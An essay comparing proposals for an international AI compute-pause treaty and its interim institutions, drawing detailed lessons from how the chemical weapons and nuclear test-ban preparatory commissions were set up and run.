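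The treaty's definition of a FLOP could also create a loophole. Miotti defines it as a 32-bit operation, but developers do most training in 16-bit or smaller formats, so a company's lawyers could argue that a huge training run contains hardly any FLOP in the treaty's sense. An agency could correct that kind of mistake in a week. A yearly conference in Geneva would review the thresholds, but the power to adjust them belongs to an agency that doesn't exist yet. Until that agency exists, the parties would probably have to amend the treaty to fix the definition.

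There is also no suitable body to receive the chip reports. Parties would send them to "relevant international authorities" and would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

The duty to negotiate an agency resembles Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires good-faith negotiations on nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must also bring those negotiations to a conclusion, which they haven't done. Miotti's version would be stronger with a deadline, and stronger still if the signing conference set up a preparatory commission on the same day.

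*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and three co-authors, sets out a more ordered process. Its first phase would prevent superintelligence for 20 years, mainly through national bans and licensing. It would prohibit, for example, AI systems that substantially improve other AI systems or can escape their operators' control. The second phase would add the international bodies: a safety commission, a joint research laboratory and a tribunal. National regulators would therefore work alone at first, and the commission would be set up once enough governments agreed on a treaty rather than on a set date.

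PauseAI, a campaign group, starts one step earlier, with a leaders' summit whose main goal is a treaty. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025), the treaty would create an international AI safety agency, among other things. Governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi since 2023, but none has produced a treaty.

### Belfield's five phases, and how far governments have got

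Belfield wants an International AI Agency that sets standards, monitors compliance and shares the benefits of AI. It would make frontier development safer rather than stop it, so a pause treaty could follow his steps for building the agency but would need to give it a different goal.

In his first phase, national AI safety institutes test the next generation of frontier models during 2025. In the second, the institutes' international network sets up ways to share data and test models together. In the third, governments use the AI summits to turn the institutes' methods into common standards. Monitoring begins in the fourth phase, first with simple checks that companies have published what they promised, then with remote checks of chips. Trial audits and inspections of data centres come last.

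Governments have done the first phase and part of the second. In late 2024, the American and British institutes began testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release. The network first met that November in San Francisco and has since run joint tests. But its purpose has shifted. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network dropped "safety" from its name at the end of that year.

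The third phase stalled early. In Seoul in May 2024, governments said they would work out thresholds for severe risk by the next summit. They had none when they met in Paris in February 2025, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Some of the work moved to the UN, as Belfield expected, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. But no international body appears to monitor companies' compliance or to have tried inspecting a data centre, so the last two phases haven't started.

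American policy also moved backwards in January 2025, when President Trump revoked an executive order that Belfield was counting on. The order had made companies report training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP. A new order in June 2026 began a classified evaluation process focused on cyber risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes that process as voluntary, contested and incomplete, with several agencies competing to lead it.

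Belfield's most useful suggestion for an interim stage is the small step of giving the summit series a permanent secretariat, which would carry work over from one summit to the next and check whether companies keep their promises. Currently, each summit's host government supplies the staff, who leave when it ends. The secretariat would effectively serve as interim staff. It could begin work without a treaty, but it could not require companies to answer its questions.

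Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which is closer to what a compute pause needs. Participating countries would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its transfers in a registry. Next they would hold sellers responsible for missing chips and use random audits to detect losses. Security features built into the chips would follow. Finally, countries outside the agency's safety regime would lose the right to import large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. All but TSMC are American, however, and a pause that included China would also need reports from Chinese chip makers such as Huawei.

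Company reports could also cover how the chips are used. Belfield would let auditors of the largest data centres see anonymised usage reports, which hide the content of the work. In November 2026 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed starting with audited company reports on compute use. An auditor could begin work under national law, and an international office could later collect the audit results.

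### Giving the institutes power to stop development

Scholefield and colleagues would use the same network of institutes but give it much more authority. Under their treaty, development above a compute threshold would require audits of the model, the company's information security and its management. The network would have "authority to pause development" when the risks are unacceptable, according to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of the proposal.

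Using the existing network of institutes would save governments from founding a new agency, but the treaty would have to turn an advisory network into a regulator. The institutes are offices of separate governments, and neither the American nor the British one appears to have legal power to stop a training run, so national legislatures would have to grant it.

The treaty would also have to settle who can order a halt. Suppose the British institute concluded that an American company's new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the American institute disagreed. If only the home country's institute could order a halt, governments could protect their own companies. If the network voted, foreign officials could stop work at an American company, which Congress would be reluctant to allow. Britain could also block the model from its own market without the network, but the company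 could go on training.

This arrangement has another weakness if used early on. Training above the threshold could continue unless the network acted, so a slow or divided network would in practice permit it. Under Miotti's cap, the same delay would leave the ban in place. A new body with few staff and untested procedures is likely to be slow, which is a good reason to prefer rules that hold when it does nothing.

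### Starting with two governments and their auditors

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, relies even less on new institutions at the start. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China first declare their computing infrastructure. The world then pauses new training runs, probably by checking that chips only run finished models. After a long negotiation, the main regulator begins work and training resumes under a joint regulatory regime in which all frontier companies publish their algorithms and give access to their models.

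The two governments could do much of the early work through controls they already have. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that they would tell chip makers to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to check. Similar controls already exist for exports, and the deal would tighten them and let both countries take part in the auditing. Customer records would help them find chips already sold. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips.

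That is a high share, but the missing 1.5 percent could matter. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents when the count began, 300,000 would be missing, enough to complete a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP in about a day. They would probably be spread across many places and owners, which would make a joint run much harder, but the auditors would still need a way to look for them.

Plan A would also enforce the deal by having China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each government would expect its rival to seize the chips and would destroy them first. This could deter a government from leaving, and no council would need to vote. It couldn't help in the first months, though, because the data centres wouldn't exist yet.

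The plan favors a temporary pause partly because treaties don't last. The American–Russian START agreements on nuclear arms, for example, fell apart after thirty years. The aim is to end the pause under good conditions rather than in a sudden race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the scenario, in which the main pause runs from 2035 to 2040 under an agreement made in 2029.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled how long such a pause could hold. In his central example, the weaker country is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up with a halted leader. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a secret project could catch up and the less time the other side would have to respond. After 24 months, catching up would take 5.7 months. Deterring cheating therefore requires more monitoring as the pause goes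 on, which eventually costs more than either country gains from cooperating. In the example, this happens at month 18.9, well short of Plan A's five years.

The model's inputs are assumptions, so its dates are only illustrations. It is more useful for showing how much the length of cooperation depends on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the two countries could not sustain the agreement even at the start. Interim inspectors with improvised tools may well be expensive for what they can detect, so a pause could become hard to sustain before its permanent organisation opened. The deadline results from the growth in chips, which suggests that an early freeze on new data centres would give the institutions more time.

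The plans differ most in what would prompt governments to create the next body:

| Plan | In place on day one | What brings the next body | What remains to be settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | An interim treaty and a board that votes by investment | A deadline tied to AGI, or 2045 | What happens if members miss the deadline |
| Miotti | A binding cap and national enforcement | A duty to negotiate | When the agency must open, and who adjusts the cap before then |
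| *A Narrow Path* | National bans and licensing | Agreement on a wider treaty | When national measures should give way to the commission |
| Belfield | National institutes and summits | Common standards and a wish to check on others | What counts as finishing a phase, and whether China joins |
| Scholefield and colleagues | National institutes with powers under a treaty | No separate agency needed | How the institutes decide together, and who enforces a halt |
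| Plan A | Two governments and their auditors | The end of negotiations on restarting | How joint staff would work during the first pause |

### Should a treaty build on existing bodies?

Scholefield and colleagues say people who want international rules are divided. Some would write a treaty and create an institution to enforce it. Others think states won't ratify such a treaty soon, and would instead coordinate through the "regime complex", the existing, overlapping AI initiatives and institutions.

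The practical case for starting with existing bodies is strong. An existing office has staff, premises, a budget and usually some secure computers. It can start a pilot project without waiting for dozens of parliaments. The safety institutes also have working relationships with AI companies, which a new agency would need years to build.

Belfield also argues that each step should increase political demand for the next. Critics of an international AI agency say that governments have no common reason to create one because they disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is. Belfield replies that the institutes' tests will produce evidence on that question. Once governments regulate their own companies, they will also want to know that other countries aren't undercutting them.

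This has worked less well than he hoped. Two years of testing gave governments much evidence about AI systems, yet the American government became more hostile to global oversight. Evidence of danger can also push a government to race if it thinks a rival will soon have the same capability. So the tests may be necessary for an agreement but do little to bring one about.

The later steps are also a different kind of work. Testing a model requires people who understand AI and a company willing to give them access, while verifying a pause requires inspectors who can count chips, search buildings and question a reluctant owner. Companies have more reason to resist these inspectors. Belfield himself recalls that the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. He also notes that the nuclear agency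 took thirteen years to agree its model inspection terms. A compute pause that began with voluntary testing could likewise stall over inspections.

Belfield thought an agency without China was more likely, partly because American export controls could encourage other countries to join. For a pause, that would leave out one of the two countries that matter most. An office that grew out of those export controls would have trouble persuading China to hand over a list of its data centres, even if its staff knew the chip trade well.

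The UN is the obvious alternative, because China accepts it and the General Assembly can create an office by resolution, with no treaty to ratify. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) urged governments to begin building a global AI agency at the UN meetings in Geneva that July. They were responding to Sam Altman, who had just proposed a forum led by the United States. The UN would suit a register of voluntary declarations better than inspections, since the American government could keep its companies out.

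A third possible home is the AI dialogue from the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. It has the right two members, the United States and China, and they could lend officials to a small joint office through an exchange of letters. But Asia Society noted in its roadmap that only Beijing had so far announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit. Neither government has an agency with clear authority over frontier AI risks, so each would have to choose one before it could lend the office officials able to speak for their government.

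## The chemical weapons ban: four years of preparation, then a full organisation

Nobody has tried any of these AI plans. The closest finished example of a treaty body built in stages is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It began work in The Hague in May 1997 after four years of preparation, and sent inspectors to Syria in 2013. The OPCW runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires states that own chemical weapons to declare them and destroy them in front of inspectors. The convention also covers civilian factories, because the ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas often have ordinary uses in inks, plastics or pesticides. A compute pause would face the same difficulty, because chips also have ordinary uses.

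### A commission created by resolution

The negotiators designed the preparatory body along with the treaty. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) appends a separate text for setting up a preparatory commission, and material for the commission to work on. When governments met in Paris in January 1993 to sign the convention, they adopted the commission text by consensus on the first day. The text, known as the Paris Resolution, took effect without anyone ratifying the convention. The UN Secretary-General convened the commission's first session in The Hague on 8 February, 26 days after the resolution was adopted.

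Some parliaments still have to approve a resolution. Ireland's constitution requires the lower house to approve international agreements that cost public money, and the Irish parliament's record contains a motion from February 1994 to approve the Paris Resolution (Oireachtas, 1994). By then the commission had been working for a year.

There was hardly any interim staff before the first session. According to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1993), the UN had planned to lend three professionals for six months, at an estimated cost of $253,600, but then couldn't release them. The organisers looked for recently retired UN officials instead. Money was easier to find, as seven governments had put $1.13 million into a trust fund run by the Netherlands, and Norway had sent the UN another $43,000 in December 1992. An AI treaty that relied on borrowed specialists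 could have the same trouble, since any office with people who understand data centres will want to keep them.

### Who could vote and who paid

Every signatory was a member of the commission, which made all its decisions by consensus. The chair changed about every six months, and each of five regional groups had a vice-chair. Two working groups, one for budgets and administration and one for verification, did most of the detailed work together with about two dozen expert groups under them.

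Because the commission decided by consensus, governments could block rules for an organisation they had not yet joined. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997) lists 162 members, but only 87 states were bound by the convention on the day it took effect, so nearly half the members had been in this position. Majority voting might have driven some of them away, though, and the commission needed them to ratify.

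Members split the cost using the UN's scale of assessments, adjusted for differences in membership. The first three-month budget was $1.8 million, more than half of it for conference services. The United States owed $453,023, China $13,953 and Nauru $181, but each could block a decision.

The commission had no legal means of punishing members that didn't pay. In mid-April 1997, two weeks before the convention took effect, 97 members still owed 11.3 million Dutch guilders out of 30.4 million for the special budget that covered the final preparations. The commission needed the money that spring, but most of it arrived later. By December, the collection rate for the commission's four years had reached 96 percent.

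### Hiring in two phases

On the fourth day of its first session, the commission created a Provisional Technical Secretariat and appointed Ian Kenyon, a British diplomat, as its executive secretary. He needed the commission's approval only for senior appointments, and all staff had to be nationals of signatory states. The commission used the UN's staff and financial rules until it had written its own, so Kenyon could start hiring immediately.

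The members also agreed that if the executive secretary came from a developed country, the first director-general of the permanent organisation should come from a developing one. Kenyon's appointment would end 30 days after the director-general started work. This early agreement settled a question that could have divided the commission for years, and it meant the executive secretary had no permanent post to campaign for.

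Nobody knew how long the provisional body would last. The convention would enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, but not before 13 January 1995, two years after it opened for signature. The secretariat therefore had to be ready for January 1995 without spending as if that date were certain.

The commission dealt with this by splitting its programme and budget into two phases. Phase I paid for a core staff of 123. Phase II would add 106 posts and pay to train inspectors, but it would start only when the 65th ratification arrived, or on 16 July 1994 if that was later. The commission revised the Phase II budget every year and kept it on hold.

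Ratifications came slowly. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Commission* (1994) recorded only one new ratification, Norway's, since the previous session four months earlier. The 65th ratification came on 31 October 1996, more than two years after the earliest possible trigger date. The core budgets for 1995 and 1996, totalling 52.2 million guilders, funded the secretariat through most of the delay. Over the commission's life, Phase I budgets came to 115.5 million guilders, or about $65 million at the exchange rate of early 1993.

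Because the larger budget was tied to ratifications, members did not have to pay inspectors to wait through 1995 and 1996. But this left only 180 days for the most demanding preparations. By 11 April 1997 the secretariat had filled 175 of its 229 authorised posts.

The fixed countdown may have helped politically by giving undecided governments a deadline. The United States and China both ratified on 25 April 1997, four days before the convention took effect. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, ratified that November. A compute-pause treaty could not safely copy the rule unchanged, since 65 ratifications might bring it into force without either of the countries it most needs.

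### Training inspectors with nothing to inspect

The secretariat could not practise on real declarations or demand access to factories. In early January 1997 it began training 148 candidates, using courses that member states offered and the commission had agreed to certify. The OPCW (2004) later acknowledged that only a few of the trainees had experience of chemical weapons or of how states make them. The secretariat had to rely heavily on the few governments that had this experience, and on others with programmes to protect their soldiers from chemical weapons.

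The course ended with trial inspections, for which China, the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Japan, Romania and Slovakia offered sites. The trainees also practised with the equipment they would later carry. The secretariat had bought about 15,000 items and checked them against specifications approved by the commission's bodies. It opened a laboratory and equipment store near The Hague in September 1996.

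The course lasted 20 weeks and began two months after the 65th ratification, so it ended nearly 30 weeks after that ratification. The convention entered into force less than 26 weeks after it, while trainees were still on trial inspections. This did little harm, because states had another 30 days to file their declarations, and the OPCW launched its first real inspection on 1 June in the United States.

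Of the 148 trainees, 135 finished. The new organisation first hired the 111 from states that had ratified the treaty. The other 24 came from states that had signed but not ratified, and it hired 14 of them later that year as their governments joined. Training people from undecided countries therefore wasted very few places, and it widened the choice of candidates. A wider choice would matter for a compute pause because few countries have many people who know large data centres well.

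But a pause would need trained people sooner. Scher and colleagues want international staff at the major data centres on the first day. On the chemical weapons timetable, recruiting would have to begin about seven months before that, and governments or companies would have to lend working data centres for practice.

### What the commission settled and what it left open

The commission agreed on a large body of usable rules, including financial regulations, a health and safety policy, a confidentiality policy, a headquarters agreement with the Netherlands, and guidelines for inspecting the plants that destroy weapons. It set standards for the laboratories that would analyse samples. It also settled small questions that would otherwise have caused confusion. For example, it required states to say which of 107 recognised map references their coordinates used.

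Its final report nevertheless has 63 entries under unresolved issues. Several concern the basic meaning of the convention. Governments had not agreed on what counted as a chemical weapon, who would pay for inspecting weapons sites, or whether castor bean plants (castor beans contain the poison ricin) had to be declared. They had no agreed list of inspection equipment and no model agreements for most types of site. They had also left much undecided about challenge inspections, including when to notify the state concerned. The executive council can stop these inspections by a three-quarters vote.

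They had also failed to agree on how to treat mixtures. The convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons agents and close relatives with few peaceful uses, Schedule 2 covers riskier industrial chemicals, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. States did not agree on whether they had to declare a plant that handled a liquid containing a few percent of a Schedule 2 chemical.

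More time would probably not have resolved the remaining questions. Late ratifications had already given the commission two years more than the convention's minimum, and it had settled many of the technical guidelines by 1995. Most of the questions still open in 1997 were ones on which governments disagreed because of cost, secrecy or commercial advantage. Because decisions required consensus, a government that preferred to leave a question open could do so by withholding its agreement.

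A compute-pause commission would face similar questions. It might agree quickly on camera specifications and then spend years deciding whether a company's older chips count, or how much of a data centre's customer list inspectors may see.

### The handover in May 1997

The convention took effect on 29 April 1997, but the organisation still had no council, director-general or budget. The conference of states parties had to elect the council first, because the council had to submit the budget to the conference and recommend a director-general for the conference to appoint. The commission had already drafted agendas and worked out the order of decisions, and the conference completed them all between 6 and 23 May.

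Unlike MIRI's September draft, the convention itself set out how the regions would share the council seats. In the first council of 41, Africa and Asia had nine seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean eight, Eastern Europe five, and the group of Western European and other states, which includes the United States, ten. Members normally serve two years, but 20 of the first members had to accept one-year terms so that half the council would change each year. The commission had failed to agree on how many of these short terms each region would take, but the conference settled it in about a week.

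Russia had chaired the commission for a period, and Kenyon had recommended a Russian as head of external relations, but Russia was not on the first council because it had not yet ratified. The conference elected it to the council in December, for a term starting in May 1998. A signatory could therefore have as much influence as any other in the provisional body and still lose its say when the permanent one opened, which gave it a good reason to ratify.

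On 13 May the conference appointed José Bustani of Brazil as director-general, as the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, reported at the time. The appointment kept the bargain of 1993. The commission had debated a draft budget at length without agreeing on it, so the council worked from a version that the executive secretary put forward on 8 May. On 23 May the conference adopted a budget of 88.9 million guilders for the rest of the year. The new bodies could vote if consensus failed, and they had inspectors to pay, which probably helps explain why they settled the budget when the commission had not.

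The OPCW's *Protocol Regarding the Transfer of Assets, Liabilities, Records and Functions* transferred the commission's equipment, contracts, files and debts to the new organisation. The director-general decided which of the commission's staff to recruit, and the protocol preserved the benefits those people had already earned. A Dutch finance ministry official acted as liquidator and prepared the commission's final accounts.

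The headquarters agreement, which gave the organisation its legal protections in the Netherlands, could not be final until the conference approved it, so the commission asked the Dutch government to apply it provisionally from 29 April. Without such a step, the staff's legal status would have been uncertain in the weeks when the first confidential declarations were due.

### The first eight months

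The OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998) covers the period up to 31 December 1997. Readers can compare its figures with the assumptions in the OPCW's *Programme and Budget and Working Capital Fund* (1997).

| | Planned or assumed in May 1997 | By 31 December 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| States parties | About 100 | 105 |
| Staff posts | 405 | 350 filled |
| Inspections | About 220 | 125 |
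| Schedule 2 factory sites | 950 | 265 declared |
| Schedule 3 factory sites | 1,500 | 394 declared |
| Sites making other organic chemicals | 15,000 | 3,589 declared |
| Spending | 88.9 million guilders | 52.7 million guilders |

The figure for planned inspections is inferred from notes to the OPCW budget, which give 22 inspections as a tenth of the year's total.

The planners judged the politics well. They expected about 100 members, and they expected Russia to join late enough that most of its inspections would fall in 1998. Either their estimates of the chemical industry were far too high, or many factories were missing from the declarations. Member governments disagreed about which was true, and the secretariat didn't have the data to decide.

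Declarations were the weakest part of the treaty's start. States had 30 days to file, and only 31 of the 87 original parties did so on time. By the end of the year, 73 of the 105 parties had filed, often incompletely. The OPCW's executive council called the number of declarations "alarmingly low", though the Acronym Institute pointed out that some council members had also filed late. The United States and Pakistan asked to see other countries' declarations while admitting that their own were missing or incomplete.

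This is a warning for a compute pause, in which declarations look like the easiest job to start early. Many governments weren't ready to fill in the forms that the office in The Hague was ready to receive. To do so, they needed a national office, a law requiring companies to report, and officials who understood the questions. By December fewer than a third of the parties had told the secretariat about any implementing law. The commission had run seminars for these national offices, but the voluntary fund for supporting them received only 436,000 guilders in four years. A register of chips would cover fewer companies, which should help, but each government would still need the power to make them report.

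The secretariat had trouble handling the declarations it did receive. By the time the convention took effect, it had installed a secure electronic system for them. Experts from five member states then audited the system and recommended security improvements, and the organisation decided not to load any declarations until it had made those improvements. Staff spent the rest of the year copying and filing confidential documents on paper, which nobody had budgeted for. A chip register should therefore have its security audit before the first declarations are due.

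### Inspectors were ready and in short supply

The inspections went much better than the paperwork. By the end of 1997, inspectors had completed 125 inspections at 107 sites in 22 countries. They visited all 34 declared weapons factories within the time limits and made initial visits to the 26 declared weapons stores by mid-November. They also watched the United States destroy 735 tonnes of nerve agent and weapons ingredients, about 2 percent of its declared stockpile. The Acronym Institute (1998) expected about 250 more inspections in the following year. The OPCW probably could not have met the early deadlines if it had begun recruiting only after the convention took effect.

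Monitoring weapons destruction in the United States took 61 percent of all inspector days, while inspections of civilian industry and other permitted uses of chemicals took only 8 percent. Inspectors stayed permanently at three American plants where destruction ran continuously, and they monitored two others. The organisation carried out far fewer inspections than planned, yet its inspectors were already working almost exactly the recommended maximum of 120 days a year.

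That maximum gives a rough idea of what permanent inspectors at data centres would require. If two inspectors had to be present every day at each of 100 sites, the number needed would be

$$100 \times 2 \times \frac{365}{120} \approx 608.$$

Data centres are less dangerous than nerve agent plants, so each inspector could probably work more days and fewer would be needed, but round-the-clock shifts would raise the number again. The OPCW had trained 135 people, and its secretariat soon began asking governments about cheaper ways to monitor the destruction plants. Cost would also be a reason for a compute pause to rely on cameras and seals once inspectors trusted them.

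Years of work on portable chemical analysis produced less. Inspectors took no analytical equipment on any inspection in 1997. When they needed a sample tested, they used the inspected country's instruments and facilities. The main device, a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, had to run in a "blinded" mode that reports only whether relevant chemicals are present, to protect a company's other secrets. At the end of the year, the secretariat was still testing the modified version, and the reference library of chemical signatures covered less than a tenth of the likely relevant compounds. Devices for checking what a chip has computed would have to protect similar secrets and could easily be as late.

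Host countries also restricted the use of approved equipment during 37 inspections, usually because it did not meet domestic standards or because they would not allow certain items on site. The conference had adopted the equipment list in May, after the commission failed to finish it, but this did not change the safety rules at each plant. Formal agreements for individual sites were also slow. By December the council had approved permanent agreements for two sites and temporary ones for five, and 78 inspected sites were still waiting.

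### Late money and mismatched figures

The new organisation ran short of cash almost immediately. It had inherited about 11 million guilders of the commission's obligations and needed some 5 million a month for salaries, rent and other fixed costs, while many members paid late. It put off hiring staff and buying equipment. When the contributions arrived in the autumn, the personnel and purchasing offices had too few staff to spend them. The organisation ended 1997 with a surplus of 36.1 million guilders, about 41 percent of its budget, so a larger reserve at the start would have helped more than a larger budget.

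*Building the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (1993) predicted a headquarters staff of 500 to 800, but the OPCW had 350 staff at the end of 1997. That was about twice as many as when it opened.

Countries' trade records often disagreed, a problem that could easily recur with chips. When one country exports a listed chemical to another, both report it, and the two figures should match. For 1997, the secretariat could not reconcile about 91 percent of declared transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals and 92 percent of those of Schedule 3 chemicals. Sometimes the importer's and exporter's amounts differed by a factor of ten or more. The unsettled rule on mixtures probably contributed, because one country could count a weak solution that its trading partner ignored.

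Chips should be easier to match because each can carry a serial number. But if two governments use different number formats, or count chips at different points in a shipment, their records will differ even when both are honest. The secretariat would spend its first year investigating false alarms, and could miss a real diversion among them. The counting rules are therefore more urgent than most of what a preparatory commission would have to settle.

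National legislatures could also settle issues that the commission had left open. In 1998 the OPCW's director-general complained that American legislation on challenge inspections, analysing samples abroad and low concentrations of chemicals departed from the spirit of the convention. The commission's list of unresolved issues included procedures for all three. Congress had set its own rules, and the OPCW then had to persuade the United States, its largest contributor, to change a law already in force.

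## The nuclear test ban: a provisional organisation with no end date

The chemical weapons commission closed after four years because its treaty took effect. In November 1996 governments set up a similar commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which outlaws all nuclear explosions. That commission is still open thirty years later because the treaty has never entered into force. It runs a worldwide monitoring network from Vienna with more than 300 staff. It is known as the CTBTO, the initials of the organisation it is preparing, which does not legally exist.

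### Forty-four states and nine hold-outs

Governments negotiated the test ban at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, so India blocked the text by refusing to agree to it. Australia then took the text to the UN in New York (Peace and Health Blog, 2026). The General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against.

India could no longer block the treaty's text, but it could still keep the treaty from taking effect. The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, these were the members of the Geneva conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. The list was meant to include every country that might be able to build a bomb, so that none would be bound while a rival could still test. India was on the list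 and had already said it would not sign.

By late 2026, 35 of the 44 had ratified. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed in 1996 but have never ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia, the ninth hold-out, ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, which President Putin presented as matching the American position. Support elsewhere is close to universal. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 was the 179th (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026), but it did not bring entry into force any closer because Tonga is not one of the 44.

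The American refusal goes back to October 1999, when 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, far short of the two-thirds needed. Opponents argued that a ban would hinder modernising the American arsenal and that other countries would cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but the Senate never held another vote on the treaty.

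### A mandate without an expiry date

The signatories created the commission at a meeting in New York on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature. Like the Paris Resolution on chemical weapons, the founding text did not depend on ratification of the main treaty. Under the CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), every signatory has a seat and a vote, whether or not it has ratified, and pays dues on an adjusted UN scale. The commission seeks consensus first, but unlike the chemical weapons commission, it can break a deadlock by voting. The chair delays any vote for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority can decide matters of substance.

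Johnson (1996) reported in *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* that the chair had to suspend the first session on 22 November because governments could not agree on a budget, a structure or personnel. The secretariat opened in Vienna the following March.

The commission's mandate lasts until the end of the first conference of states parties. That conference cannot meet until all 44 states ratify, so what looked in 1996 like an ordinary handover clause has given the commission a mandate with no end date. Governments don't have to vote to renew the mandate, which protects the commission from any member that would like to close it. But members also have no set time to review whether a provisional body is still the right arrangement.

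### A network that works before the treaty does

The resolution lets the commission build the treaty's monitoring system and run it "provisionally as necessary" until the formal organisation takes over. That short phrase is the legal basis for nearly everything the commission is known for. The treaty provides for 337 facilities, and the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives their state at the end of that year:

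| Facility | What it detects or does | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | Shock waves in the ground, reported continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | Shock waves, reported on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound travelling through the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles and, at some sites, gases | 80 | 73 |
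| Laboratories | Analyse samples from the radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

The network is therefore 91 percent complete. Shock waves from an explosion or earthquake reach each seismic station at a slightly different time, and analysts in Vienna use the differences to locate the source. The shape of the waves helps them distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Only radioactive traces can show that an explosion was nuclear, and these may take days to drift to a station or never escape from underground. The commission sends the data and its analysis to the signatories, which decide for themselves what happened.

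The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna. North Korea had not signed the treaty, but detection didn't require its consent because the stations are in other countries. Daryl Kimball, who directs an American research group, thinks the system already works better than the treaty's negotiators expected (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

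China and the United States have not ratified the treaty, but both host stations in its monitoring network. The commission certified an infrasound station in China in 2025.

The commission's legal arrangements are less complete than its monitoring hardware. Of the 89 countries that host facilities, 50 have signed an agreement setting out the commission's rights there, and only 42 of those agreements are in force. The agreements cover practical matters, such as importing a replacement detector without paying duty. An interim AI body that wanted to keep cameras running in data centres would need similar agreements, and after thirty years the test-ban commission has them in force with fewer than half its hosts.

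### Nobody can go and look

The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, in which a team could search a suspicious area for radioactive gas, disturbed ground or signs of drilling. These inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. An executive council of 51 states would have to approve each one with at least 30 votes, and only the conference of states parties can elect the council. For now, the commission can only prepare for inspections by writing the manual, buying and testing equipment, and training inspectors. Its inspection division has 33 staff. The commission held a large practice inspection in Jordan in 2014, and Namibia agreed to host the next one in 2026.

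This gap became a serious problem early in 2026, when the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. China denied it. The treaty bans any explosion that involves a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Kimball describes the available data from the commission's stations and from civilian networks as inconclusive. Seismic data may not distinguish a nuclear explosion that small from a chemical one or a small earthquake.

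President Trump had already said in October 2025 that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis", citing other countries' programmes. It had not done so by September 2026. But a country can still cite an accusation that nobody can prove or disprove as a reason to test, and such an accusation damages the ban whether or not it is true.

Governments could fill part of the gap without ratifying anything. In 2005, experts from outside government proposed voluntary transparency measures at the test sites, but some states called the idea premature. According to the Arms Control Association, Jill Hruby, then head of the American agency that maintains nuclear warheads, suggested in 2023 that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to monitor each other's small underground experiments. The three governments have not set up such monitoring, which would have been easier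 to arrange before one side accused the others of cheating.

A provisional body for a compute pause would start out able to detect less from a distance than the test-ban commission can. Seismometers can pick up a sizeable explosion from another continent, but a training run sends out no comparable signal. Satellites may show a large building and its power supply, but not what the chips inside are doing. Verification would therefore depend mostly on access to sites, which the test-ban commission lacks, and the signatories would have to agree to some of that access at the start.

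### Permanent costs, provisional money

The commission's budget for 2026 is $139.3 million, the same as for 2025, which is a small cut after inflation. It had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts at the end of 2025. Much of the budget goes on upkeep. In 2025 the commission maintained or gave technical support to more than 130 stations, and it warned members that some equipment had passed the end of its useful life.

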